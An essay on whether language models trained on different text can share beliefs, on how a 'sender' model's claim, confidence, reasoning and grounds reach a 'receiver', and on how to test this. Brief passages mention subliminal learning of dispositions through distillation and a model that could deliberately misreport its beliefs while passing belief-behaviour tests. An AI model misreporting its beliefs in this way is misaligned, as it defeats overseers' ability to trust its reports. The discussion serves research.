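# Sharing beliefs and reasoning between language models trained on different data

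## What one language model can pass to another

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues, and it answers questions by producing such continuations. Developers train their models on different collections of text, and people increasingly give one model's output to another. For example, an assistant may read a report that another company's system wrote, or a small model may finish a problem that a larger one began. How the second model should treat this material depends on what exactly the first model passed on.

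Suppose a user asks two models whether the lighthouse on a certain island went out of service before 1950. The models learned from different text, and each gives a probability of 0.8 that it did. The user then shows the first model's answer to the second and asks the second to rely on it. The first model is the *sender*, the one whose belief or reasoning somebody passes on, and the second is the *receiver*.

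The receiver can't tell from the two numbers alone whether it should now be more confident. The sender may have learned the date from one travel article that dozens of websites copied, while the receiver learned it from four reports in regional newspapers, one of which gives a later date. Or both may have learned it from the same travel article, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

Real pairs of this kind exist, and outsiders can inspect the training text for a few of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models released together with their training text, a mix of about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that includes crawled web pages and academic PDFs. *Apertus* (2025) describes another fully open model, trained on 15 trillion tokens of web text in 1,811 languages. A model's *training distribution* is the mix of text and other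 data it learned from. These two distributions differ a good deal, but both draw on the web, so a much-copied article could easily appear in both.

### How text becomes weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of training. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and its *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. In pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples, or with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check.

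Pre-training does not check when the lighthouse closed. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that pre-training teaches a model to predict text, whether or not the text is true. Truthfulness becomes a target only if developers add it, for instance by rewarding truthful answers or choosing text for its truth.

The weights also cannot hold all of the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of the models it measured at about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly per weight. If that rate holds for a model with seven billion weights, the model can memorize about three gigabytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates, at four bytes per token, that the first training stage of the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3 used 23.7 terabytes, about 7,500 times as much.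 Text compresses well, but even after tenfold compression the training text would be several hundred times larger than what the model could memorize. A model may well reproduce particular passages, especially ones that recur. But for most of what it learned, it keeps no copy of the documents that it could check when a user asks where the lighthouse date came from.

### What a prompt changes

A *prompt* is the text a user gives the model, and the *context* is all the input the model uses to produce the next token. The context consists of the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents, and the model's own output so far. It changes the model's answer but not its weights.

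The effect can be large even when the prompt adds no fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as one head of state following another, and tested four open models on them. Among the records for which a model could produce the newer name, between 4 and 10 percent were conflicts, meaning that the model favoured the older name when the question carried no date and the newer name when it did. A one-line date prefix brought out the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these conflicts. The weights contained both names throughout. The same weights that gave the lighthouse claim a probability of 0.8 might therefore have given a different number if the question had been worded differently.

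Longer contexts can move a model further. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 percent after it debated moral dilemmas and safety questions. On political questions, they shifted by 1.7 percent after it had searched for and read material by itself. But models also often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training, as Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. So a receiver that reads the sender's answer may change its own too much, or hardly at all.

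Here, a *belief* is a state that makes a model treat a claim as true or probable across its answers, inferences and choices, though philosophers dispute whether any such state is a belief in the full human sense. Part of this definition can be tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well.

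The belief a model reports can depend on its context as well as its weights. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and after each piece of reasoning asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning had come before. The sender in the lighthouse case is therefore better understood as a model in a particular conversation, since a fresh conversation with the same model might yield 0.7.

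The text a model writes between a question and its final answer is a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought. Developers train some models to write one because working through intermediate steps improves results on hard problems. The trace enters the context as the model writes it, and each later token depends on it. For the lighthouse, a model might write that the navy put an automatic beacon on the neighbouring island in 1947 and the keepers left the next year, so the light was out of service before 1950. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reasoning that Travels* that a trace need not reflect the computation that produced the answer, although it can still carry information that another model can use. The sender might have reached 0.8 because of the copied travel article, even though its trace describes the beacon.

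### Claim, confidence, steps and grounds

A user who passes on "the sender's view" of the lighthouse could mean any of four things. The first is the claim itself, that the lighthouse went out of service before 1950. Even a bare claim can change meaning between models, because "out of service" might mean that the keepers left or that the light went dark, and models trained on different text may lean towards different readings.

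The 0.8 is the sender's confidence. A user can ask the model to write down such a number, or a researcher can compute one from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible replies. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?", where p is the claim, and dividing the total probability of every way of agreeing by the total for agreeing and disagreeing. If agreement gets 0.60, disagreement gets 0.15 and evasive replies get the rest, the confidence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. Neither method guarantees *calibration*, which is a match between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. About four in five of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives 0.8 are true.

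The reasoning steps are the inferences that lead to the claim. In this example, they lead from the beacon and the keepers' departure to the date. The grounds are the evidence or training text the belief rests on. Good steps can start from bad grounds. For instance, the inference about the beacon is reasonable, but it doesn't support the date if the navy never built a beacon.

Claim and confidence can agree perfectly while the grounds differ, and a coin shows by how much. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, consider an observer whose *prior* (the probabilities an agent holds before it receives the evidence in question) treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, this observer predicts heads on the next toss with probability

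$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

In Li and colleagues' example, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5. The same rule gives 0.8, the lighthouse number, to an observer who sees three heads in three tosses (4/5) and to one who sees thirty-one heads in thirty-eight (32/40). If each then sees one tail, the first observer's estimate drops to 4/6, about 0.67, and the second's to 32/41, about 0.78. Li and colleagues call this a difference in *weight*, which is how much new evidence a belief can withstand, counted in observations.

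If a harbour log from 1953 turns up and lists the light as working, a belief based on one travel article should fall further than one based on several independent reports, even though both began at 0.8. The two models may not behave this way, because training does not count evidence as the ideal observer does. Forty copies of one article can supply forty training examples, even though they amount to only one independent report.

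The steps may also differ. The sender wrote out an argument from the beacon, while the receiver may have produced its 0.8 immediately, without an argument. If the user passes on only "before 1950, probability 0.8", the receiver cannot tell these situations apart.

### How the sender's view can reach the receiver

Language models usually pass information to each other as plain text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) describes text as the only channel that cooperating models use in deployed systems, because it is the only representation all models share. Text can express the claim, the confidence, the steps and the grounds, provided that the sender can write them down. The sender may be unable to do this for the grounds. A model that has just read the travel article can quote it, but one that answers from its weights may cite a plausible source that does not exist.

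A developer can also have the sender fill in an *interchange format*, an agreed, structured notation that different systems can write and read. For the lighthouse, it might be a record with separate fields for the claim, the date of the question, the probability, each inference and each source. Omissions are then easy to notice, because they leave a field empty. But the same field can still mean different things to different systems. One sender may enter a probability that it wrote when asked, and another may enter a probability computed from its possible replies.

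The third route is to pass internal states instead of text. These are long arrays of numbers that a model computes while processing its context. They include activations, which pass from layer to layer, and the key-value cache, which stores information about the context that the model uses for each new token. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) describes how one model can use another's cache. The sender builds a cache from its own input, a learned transformation converts it into a form the receiver can use, and the receiver answers from the converted cache and any input of its own. Copies of the same model can share a cache directly, but different models generally need the conversion. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of work up to July 2026, counts an exchange as this kind only if the internal state affects the receiver's computation without being fully converted to text along the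 way. The user in the lighthouse case could not read such a message directly and would have to run experiments to find out what it contained.

Finally, a developer can train the receiver on the sender's output, a technique called *distillation*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation changes the receiver's weights, so its effect outlasts the conversation. With the other routes, the receiver can read "the sender gives this 0.8" and compare that with what it learned itself. Distillation removes this safeguard because the sender's influence becomes an unlabeled part of the receiver's own answer.

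Training on another model's output can also pass on things the output never states. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher's preferences or dispositions from text that researchers have filtered to remove every meaningful trace of them. That account covers students that share the teacher's starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without shared starting weights, and also between models with different training text, sizes and architectures. These findings concern preferences and dispositions rather than factual beliefs, but they mean that a developer cannot list what a receiver has picked up just by reading the text it trained on.

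The lighthouse case leaves three questions open. Can two models trained on different text hold the same belief, or do they only give the same answer? Can people put reasoning into a format that any model could use? And what information about the sender does the receiver, or the person who runs it, need before relying on the sender's 0.8?

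## Deciding what counts as the same belief

Two models can share a belief about the lighthouse only if each has a belief about it and the two beliefs are the same. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a model to have a belief and what makes two beliefs the same, and the answers affect how an experimenter should compare the models. On some accounts, the experimenter should trace where the models' words came from, while on others, the experimenter should compare the conclusions the models draw, whatever text they learned from.

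### Whether language models have beliefs

Most philosophers understand a belief as an attitude towards the truth of a claim, but they disagree about what it takes to have that attitude. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains, representationalists look for an internal state that represents the claim, while dispositionalists look at how the believer behaves. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if an observer can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief.

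Hofweber and colleagues argue that beliefs have to meet a standard of truth. Someone who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if this is false, while someone who only imagines it is not. In a model that has only gone through pre-training, a state that leads it to predict the wrong year for the lighthouse is working properly if most websites give that year. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world. Models whose developers made truthfulness a target may have beliefs, and so may models that take in images from a camera.

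One objection to the claim that language models have beliefs is that human raters reward the answers they believe, which are not always true. Hofweber and colleagues accept that this needs more work, but point out that philosophers face a similar problem with human perception, which may connect people only to how things appear. If the objection ruled out beliefs in models, it might rule them out in people too.

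Theories based on behaviour attribute beliefs more readily. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all the viable ones attribute beliefs to language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. This conclusion may be too hasty, because some versions of interpretationism would also attribute beliefs to a thermometer. An interpretationist can add background conditions that a thermometer fails, but must specify them, and a language model might fail them too.

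How well these attributions predict behaviour has changed considerably. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested models with about 100 million weights, whose answers were less than 70 percent consistent across paraphrases of the same question. Smolin and Wilder predicted a highly capable model's answers from the single number they had inferred, and their predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. The predictions also held up for kinds of instruction and subject areas that they had left out when fitting the method. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the inferred number is a belief.

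Sceptics can also point to how easily models give up a claim. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed eight models from October 2025 and eight successors to abandon five well-established claims, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, without offering evidence against them. In one conversation, they got the model to agree that partners need shared beliefs, then made denying evolution a condition of the partnership. In some conversations, models reversed their position on a claim or suspended judgment, although some of the newer models held out longer.

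Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these claims were not *core* beliefs, which a thinker protects because many other beliefs depend on them. People readily drop ordinary beliefs, such as where a friend lives, when someone corrects them, and this doesn't mean they never held those beliefs. But the models dropped the claims without any new evidence, which is another reason to attribute a belief to a model in a particular conversation.

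Role play is harder to deal with. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that when an experimenter tries to change a model's belief, it is difficult to tell whether the belief has changed, the model is playing a part, or it now has a reason to mislead. Any of these could explain why a model says Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Testing many kinds of output helps, because a model that is only playing along may still make choices that depend on Madrid being the capital. If the part extends to every answer and choice in the conversation, an interpretationist would say that the model in that conversation has the belief, while a representationalist would want to examine the model's internal representations.

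Some sceptics argue more simply that a model believes nothing because it only predicts tokens. This assumes that predicting tokens excludes having beliefs, which is the point in dispute. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds that arguments meant to debunk minds in language models often assume their conclusion in this way.

I think we can compare the two models' states without deciding whether they are beliefs, since even a sceptic about that can ask whether the states have the same function.

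### The same truth conditions

On the simplest test, two beliefs are the same if they would be true in exactly the same circumstances. Suppose the lighthouse keepers left in 1948 and an automatic lamp burned until 1955. If the sender takes "out of service" to mean that the light went dark, and the receiver takes it to mean that the keepers left, then the sender's belief is false and the receiver's is true. They have different beliefs, even though they use the same words and assign the same probability of 0.8.

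The philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) implies that a model's own associations don't settle what its words are about. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) retells his example of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets think and say the same things about "water", but the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

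Tyler Burge extended the argument from surroundings to the community, and from words to beliefs, in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He describes a patient who wrongly believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, when arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments. There the man has a different belief, which may be true. Philosophers use the term *externalism* for the view that something outside the believer helps determine what a belief is about.

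The lighthouse example can be turned into a Twin Earth case. Suppose two islands with the same name each had a lighthouse with keepers and a naval beacon nearby. The sender learned only about one island and the receiver only about the other. The models might answer every question alike and still have beliefs about different lighthouses. An experimenter could discover this only by examining the training text and finding out which island its writers were describing.

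All this assumes that a model's words refer to something. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that they may. They imagine ants whose tracks happen to look like a sentence about the mathematician Peano, and a person, Luke, who has read a single false sentence about him. Luke's words refer to Peano, unlike the ants' tracks, because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's words may refer to things it has never encountered.

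The idea behind this comes from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of a speaker who can talk about zebras by belonging to a chain of communication that began with zebras.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone cannot determine what the word refers to. Every sample of water in the history of the word "water" also contained oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. He adds that Kripke required each person who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

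Koch argues in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that a model doesn't need an intention to keep a name's reference fixed. People need one because they are free to use an old name for something new. Developers build a model to continue the uses in its training text, and Koch thinks this also keeps the reference fixed. He doesn't solve the problem about oxygen, but human speakers face it too, and if Koch is right, whatever solves it for them also solves it for a model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds instead that a model's names don't belong to human chains of communication, but that its outputs can still be true or false.

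Mandelkern and Linzen note that even a single model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could also leave the reference of its words indeterminate. For instance, a model that learned from British and American writers has no single community to settle what "football" refers to, a problem people also have on a smaller scale.

If the models' words refer to the same lighthouse and the same kind of closure, the beliefs are the same on this test, even though the sender's evidence is a travel article and the receiver's is four newspaper reports.

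### The same inferences

Inferentialists hold that the content of a claim depends on what follows from it and what it follows from. An experimenter might ask both models whether a ship could have steered by the light on a night in 1953. If the sender answers no and the receiver answers yes, they probably understand "out of service" differently. This test doesn't require seeing any training text, but it would miss the case of the two islands, where all the inferences match.

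The philosopher Robert Brandom distinguished weak, strong and hyper-inferentialism, and *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. Weak inferentialism holds that inferential links are necessary for meaning. Strong inferentialism holds that they are sufficient, provided they include the situations in which a speaker may make a claim and what the speaker may do as a result. For the claim that a lighthouse is out, these could be seeing a dark tower and steering by another light. Hyper-inferentialism holds that links between sentences are sufficient on their own. A model that handles only text has only these links, while one that also takes in images could come closer to the strong form.

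The usual difficulty is deciding how many inferences have to match. The sender connects the closure with a naval beacon of 1947, which the receiver may never have encountered. If every connection counts, this gives them different beliefs about the lighthouse, the navy, and everything connected with it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this objection in *Holism* (1992), named after the view that the content of each belief depends on its relations to the rest. Any two people differ in some of their beliefs, so holism seems to leave no two people with a shared belief. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, add that on this view a speaker and a hearer with different vocabularies could never attach the same meaning to a sentence. Two models trained on different text would be in the same position.

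An inferentialist could count only the inferences that belong to the meaning of the claim. The inference that a dark lighthouse gives no light would count, but the story about the beacon would not. However, W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that nobody can draw a principled line between what is true because of meaning and what is true because of how the world is. An experimenter can still draw a line for a particular purpose, and say that two models have the same belief if they agree on the inferences that matter for it. Someone reconstructing shipping routes needs the models to agree about which ships could see the light, and can ignore the beacon.

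Grindrod and colleagues report another answer, from Brandom. He holds that speakers communicate by keeping track of what each is committed to, and that they don't need to have the same content in mind. A receiver could thus record that the sender is committed to the claim that there was no light in 1953, even if the receiver uses "out of service" differently. Fodor and Lepore objected that this still depends on some account of when two contents are similar.

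If every inference counts, two models that accept a claim on different grounds have different beliefs, because the steps from the grounds to the claim are themselves inferences. If only selected inferences count, the models can share the belief as long as those steps are not among them.

### Similar content

Perhaps two beliefs need only have similar contents to count as the same. Paul Churchland proposed in 1979 that the activity of a group of neurons is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron, and that nearby points have similar contents. Fodor and Lepore replied that any two things are similar in some respect, so he had to say which respects matter and why those dimensions are the right ones. If two brains have different numbers of neurons, their spaces have different numbers of dimensions, so it isn't clear how to measure the distance between a point in one and a point in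 the other.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found a way around the last difficulty in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). They trained small neural networks to classify colours, giving them different input codes and different numbers of internal units. For each pair of colours $i$ and $j$, they measured how far apart a network placed them:

$$d_A(i,j) = \lVert a_i - a_j \rVert,$$

where $a_i$ is the pattern of internal activity that colour $i$ produces in network A. They did the same for network B and checked whether the two sets of distances were correlated. No distance ever runs from one network's space to the other's. The distances turned out to be highly correlated, even between networks with different input codes, and Churchland used the method in his own defence.

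Fodor and Lepore's more general answer was that similarity presupposes identity. To say that two systems place red in similar positions relative to orange and blue, someone has to establish which state in each system represents orange. Laakso and Cottrell could do this because they showed both networks the same colours. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related problem for recent models. Showing that two models organise their internal states alike doesn't settle what those states represent. In their example, based on Fodor's work, a badly lit horse triggers the same state as a dog, and something has to explain why the state represents dogs and not dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state and whether that use helps the system succeed at a task.

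Grindrod and colleagues think similarity can still answer the objection to holism, and they tested how much a word's position changes when the training text changes. Their simplest model counted which words occurred within ten words of each other in Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a novel of about 522,000 words. They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. The word "know" kept the same nine nearest neighbours in the same order. "Glass", which Stein uses twice and Hemingway five times, moved from near "chandeliers" and "prisms" to near "saucer" and "waiter".

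In a larger test, they added a philosophy encyclopedia of 21 million words to 143 million words of Wikipedia. The word "can" barely moved, but "atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia, gained noticeably different neighbours.

These were simple models that give each word a single position, unlike current language models, which adjust it to the context. If the pattern carries over, two models are likely to represent common words such as "before" very similarly, and less similarly the name of a small island that appeared only a few times in one model's training data. Similar words can also make different claims. In the Wikipedia model, "can" and "must" had a similarity of 0.89 on a scale where identical words score 1, but saying that a keeper can leave is different from saying that the keeper must leave.

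It remains unclear how similar two beliefs must be to count as the same. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed to varying degrees, and that people notice a mismatch only when it has consequences. For example, a dinner guest who says he likes peas may not realize that his host means something different by "peas" until he is served marrowfat peas. In the lighthouse example, a historian might never notice a difference that would matter a great deal to someone investigating a shipwreck in 1953.

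On this view, beliefs with different grounds can be more or less similar. They might be almost identical on a measure that compares only the claims, but would be further apart on one that also includes the beacon and the newspaper reports.

### The best overall interpretation

An experimenter could also look for the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything each model does, and check whether it attributes the same belief to both. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that there may be more than one best interpretation. He imagined a linguist translating a completely unknown language, whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" also fits, because such a part is present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could try to decide between them by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must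 first translate the word for "same", and translating that word differently can preserve "undetached rabbit part". Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

Suppose the receiver writes that the light went out of service in 1948 and that ships steered by it in 1953. This may mean that the keepers left while the lamp kept burning, or that the lamp went out and ships used the white tower as a landmark by day. More questions would probably decide between these two readings, but Quine claims that some rival readings would fit every answer.

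Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) relies on the principle of charity, by which an interpreter should treat speakers as mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Charity rules out the reading on which the receiver believes both that the lamp is dark and that ships steer by its beam. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson also argued that people can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement. Two models that disagree about when the lighthouse closed must therefore agree about much else, such as what a lighthouse is and how years follow each other. Otherwise, there would be no reason to think that both had beliefs about lighthouses.

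Davidson accepted some of Quine's indeterminacy and compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If he is right, an experimenter can compare the two models as long as they use the same interpretive scheme for both.

Charity could also hide a real contradiction. Hofweber and colleagues point out that training text is full of contradictions, so a model that contradicts itself may have learned its text well. An interpreter who always looks for a consistent reading would miss the contradiction. Smolin and Wilder's method shows how to make charity testable. They assumed that a stronger belief in a claim never makes a model less likely to choose the action that suits that claim. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour, so a good fit would not be evidence for the attributed belief. The restriction makes it possible for the attribution to fail, and the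 predictions were much poorer for weaker models.

Whether different grounds matter here depends on how much behaviour the interpreter considers. An interpreter who looks only at the models' present answers would attribute the same belief to both, but one who also looks at how they respond to new evidence might not, as with the two observers of the coin.

### What the receiver takes over

If the receiver forms its belief by accepting what the sender wrote, the belief may also depend on the sender's reasons. Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) compares this acceptance with memory. In a long proof, memory lets the reasoner use an earlier result without proving it again, but adds nothing to the result's support. Similarly, a hearer may accept what someone presents as true if the hearer understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. The hearer's knowledge then depends partly on the speaker's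 reasons, which the hearer may be unable to state. If the speaker doesn't believe the claim or has no good support for it, the hearer cannot come to know it by relying on the speaker alone.

In the lighthouse example, the receiver therefore takes over the claim together with whatever support the sender had, which may be only the travel article. The sender must also have a belief to pass on. Burge justified the hearer's trust partly by arguing that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source tends towards the truth. Language models weaken this argument because after pre-training they produce intelligible text whether or not it is true.

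Jennifer Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that hearers learn from what speakers say, not from what they believe. Her best-known example is a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately because the school requires it. The pupils come to know facts that their teacher doesn't believe. Lackey thinks the statements must be reliable and that hearers also need some positive reasons of their own for accepting them.

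Lackey's account fits language models more easily, because it applies even if the sender has no beliefs. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* goes further, arguing that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs even if those outputs have no meaning. But someone who relies on Lackey's account needs to find out how often the sender's statements on the relevant subjects are true, since fluency doesn't indicate accuracy.

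The two accounts also differ about what the models share afterwards. On Burge's account, the receiver ends up with the sender's claim and part of the sender's support for it, even if the receiver already had its own grounds. On Lackey's account, the receiver may come to know that the lighthouse closed before 1950 from a sender that has no beliefs, in which case the two models don't share a belief.

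An experimenter who wanted to apply these accounts to the two models would have to check different things:

| Test | What to check | In the lighthouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Same truth conditions | What the words refer to, by tracing them through each model's training text and the communities that wrote it | Whether both models' texts describe the same island and the same kind of closure |
| Same inferences | Which conclusions each model draws from the claim, and what it would accept as support, over a list fixed in advance | Whether each model says that a ship could have steered by the light in 1953 |
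| Similar content | Whether both models place matched items in similar relations, and how much difference the task allows | Whether "out of service" is close to "dark" in one model and to "unmanned" in the other |
| Best interpretation | Whether one scheme, with the same assumptions about rationality, predicts both models' answers and choices | Whether the same reading of "closed before 1950" fits how both models plan a voyage and assess a new document |
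| Testimony, on Burge's account | Whether the sender has the belief and good support for it, and whether the receiver understands the claim in the same way | Whether the sender's 0.8 rests on reliable reports or on one copied article |
| Testimony, on Lackey's account | How often the sender's statements of this kind are true, and what reasons the receiver has to accept them | How often the sender gives the right closing date for lighthouses with good records |

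## Testing whether two models hold a belief in the same way

An experimenter can test whether two models hold the lighthouse belief in the same way by taking both through the same three steps. The experimenter first asks about the claim in several ways, because a single answer may depend heavily on how the question is asked. The next step is to check inferences and choices that should depend on the claim, such as whether to send a ship past the island on a dark night in 1953. Finally, the experimenter gives both models the same new evidence and compares how far their answers move. Two models that both give the claim a probability of 0.8 may differ only in this last step, like the two observers of the coin.

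### Several ways of asking

A model can express a probability without stating one. If a prompt lists coin tosses as H and T, the experimenter can read the probability that the model assigns to H as the next token. Li and colleagues call this the *continuation*. The experimenter can also ask the model how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and divide the answer by a hundred to get the *estimate*. An ideal observer would give the same probability both ways.

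Small models often give estimates of a probability that don't match their continuations. Li and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, records of 64 tosses with different proportions of heads. Its continuation followed the proportion with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be an exact match, but its estimate had a slope of only 0.02. When the prompt instead gave a source's opinion about the probability of heads, the slopes were 0.01 for the continuation and 0.99 for the estimate. An experimenter who compared one model's continuations with another's estimates could therefore find a disagreement between two copies of the same model. The gap between continuations and estimates was smaller in some larger models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, whose estimates followed the record with a slope of 0.97.

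The wording of the question matters too. Asking for the probability of heads on the next toss, rather than the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses, raised the slopes of the three smallest models' estimates from 0.02–0.32 to 0.43–0.66, although the two questions should be equivalent. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) adds that a model's reported probability may jump to an extreme or stick at a round number, which could hide how much its belief has changed.

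The experimenter should ask both models the same questions many times, in fresh conversations, and compare their answers to each question. The answers will still vary somewhat. Li and colleagues measured how much a model's answers varied when they changed only the wording of the evidence, and treated two results as equivalent only if they differed by less than that.

### Inferences and choices

If a lighthouse closed for good before 1950, it was closed in 1953, so a model should give the second claim at least as high a probability as the first. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested whether models' answers are consistent with such entailments and found that larger models in the Mistral family did somewhat better. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models' judgments often violated identities from probability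 theory in the same systematic ways as people's.

Someone with incoherent probabilities can also lose money to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that look fair to them but guarantee a loss. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) put 14 related forecasting questions to GPT-OSS-120B for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. For 48 of those combinations, a trader could have used the answers to lock in a profit of at least 0.1 percent of the stake.

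However, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that someone may sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. They instead tested whether a model's reported probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

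If the reported probability reflects all the model's information about the diagnosis, the model's decisions should contain no further information about who is ill. For example, among patients given a 0.3 probability of illness, those the model diagnosed as ill should be ill no more often than the rest. Yamin and colleagues found extra information in the decisions for all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though the amount was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout.

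They also checked whether a higher reported probability made a model more inclined towards the decisions that suit illness. The results were compatible with this in 15 of the 16 combinations, although six of those showed no clear trend. A model that passes both tests behaves like some roughly rational agent with the belief it reports, but it may not hold that belief, because a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could behave the same way.

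Smolin and Wilder tested, in nine models, whether the number they inferred from three reports of probability predicted 13 decisions, and whether the number they inferred from the decisions predicted the reports. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different forms. A model might have to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 20 percent. In another version, it could accept a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In a third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. An agent that maximizes its expected score would change its decision at 20 percent in all three.

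For the most capable models, the inferred number explained about 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers it was used to predict. In the best models, a single numerical report had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. Their choices still varied with their reports, so an experimenter could compare the direction and size of the changes, but shouldn't infer a weak model's probability from a single bet.

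The report and the choice should also come after the same piece of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder found that answers predicted each other better when they came after the same reasoning than when they came after different pieces of reasoning about the same patient or game.

These tests involved single decisions, and the connection between beliefs and actions may be weaker when a model acts over many steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that moved through simple grid worlds described in text. The models reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision, but changes in their reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in their preferred action.

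Looking inside a model can't replace testing its choices. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict sequences, then trained them further on a task for which part of what they had learned was irrelevant. After one common kind of further training, the irrelevant information was still 98 percent as easy to recover from the activations as before, but its influence on the networks' decisions had dropped to 15 percent of what it had been. Two models could therefore both contain the closing date of the lighthouse, but only one might use it to plan a voyage.

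### Content and weight

The last stage of the procedure requires measuring how firmly a model holds its answer. Li and colleagues use the belief's *weight* for this, which they distinguish from its *content*, the probability the model gives now.

The ideal observer's rule for the next toss follows from a prior that treats all biases alike. A coin whose chance of heads is θ produces a particular series of $k$ heads and $n-k$ tails with probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. To predict the next toss, the observer averages θ over all its possible values, giving more importance to values that make the observed series more probable:

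$$p = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{k+1}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta} = \frac{(k+1)!\,(n-k)!\,/\,(n+2)!}{k!\,(n-k)!\,/\,(n+1)!} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

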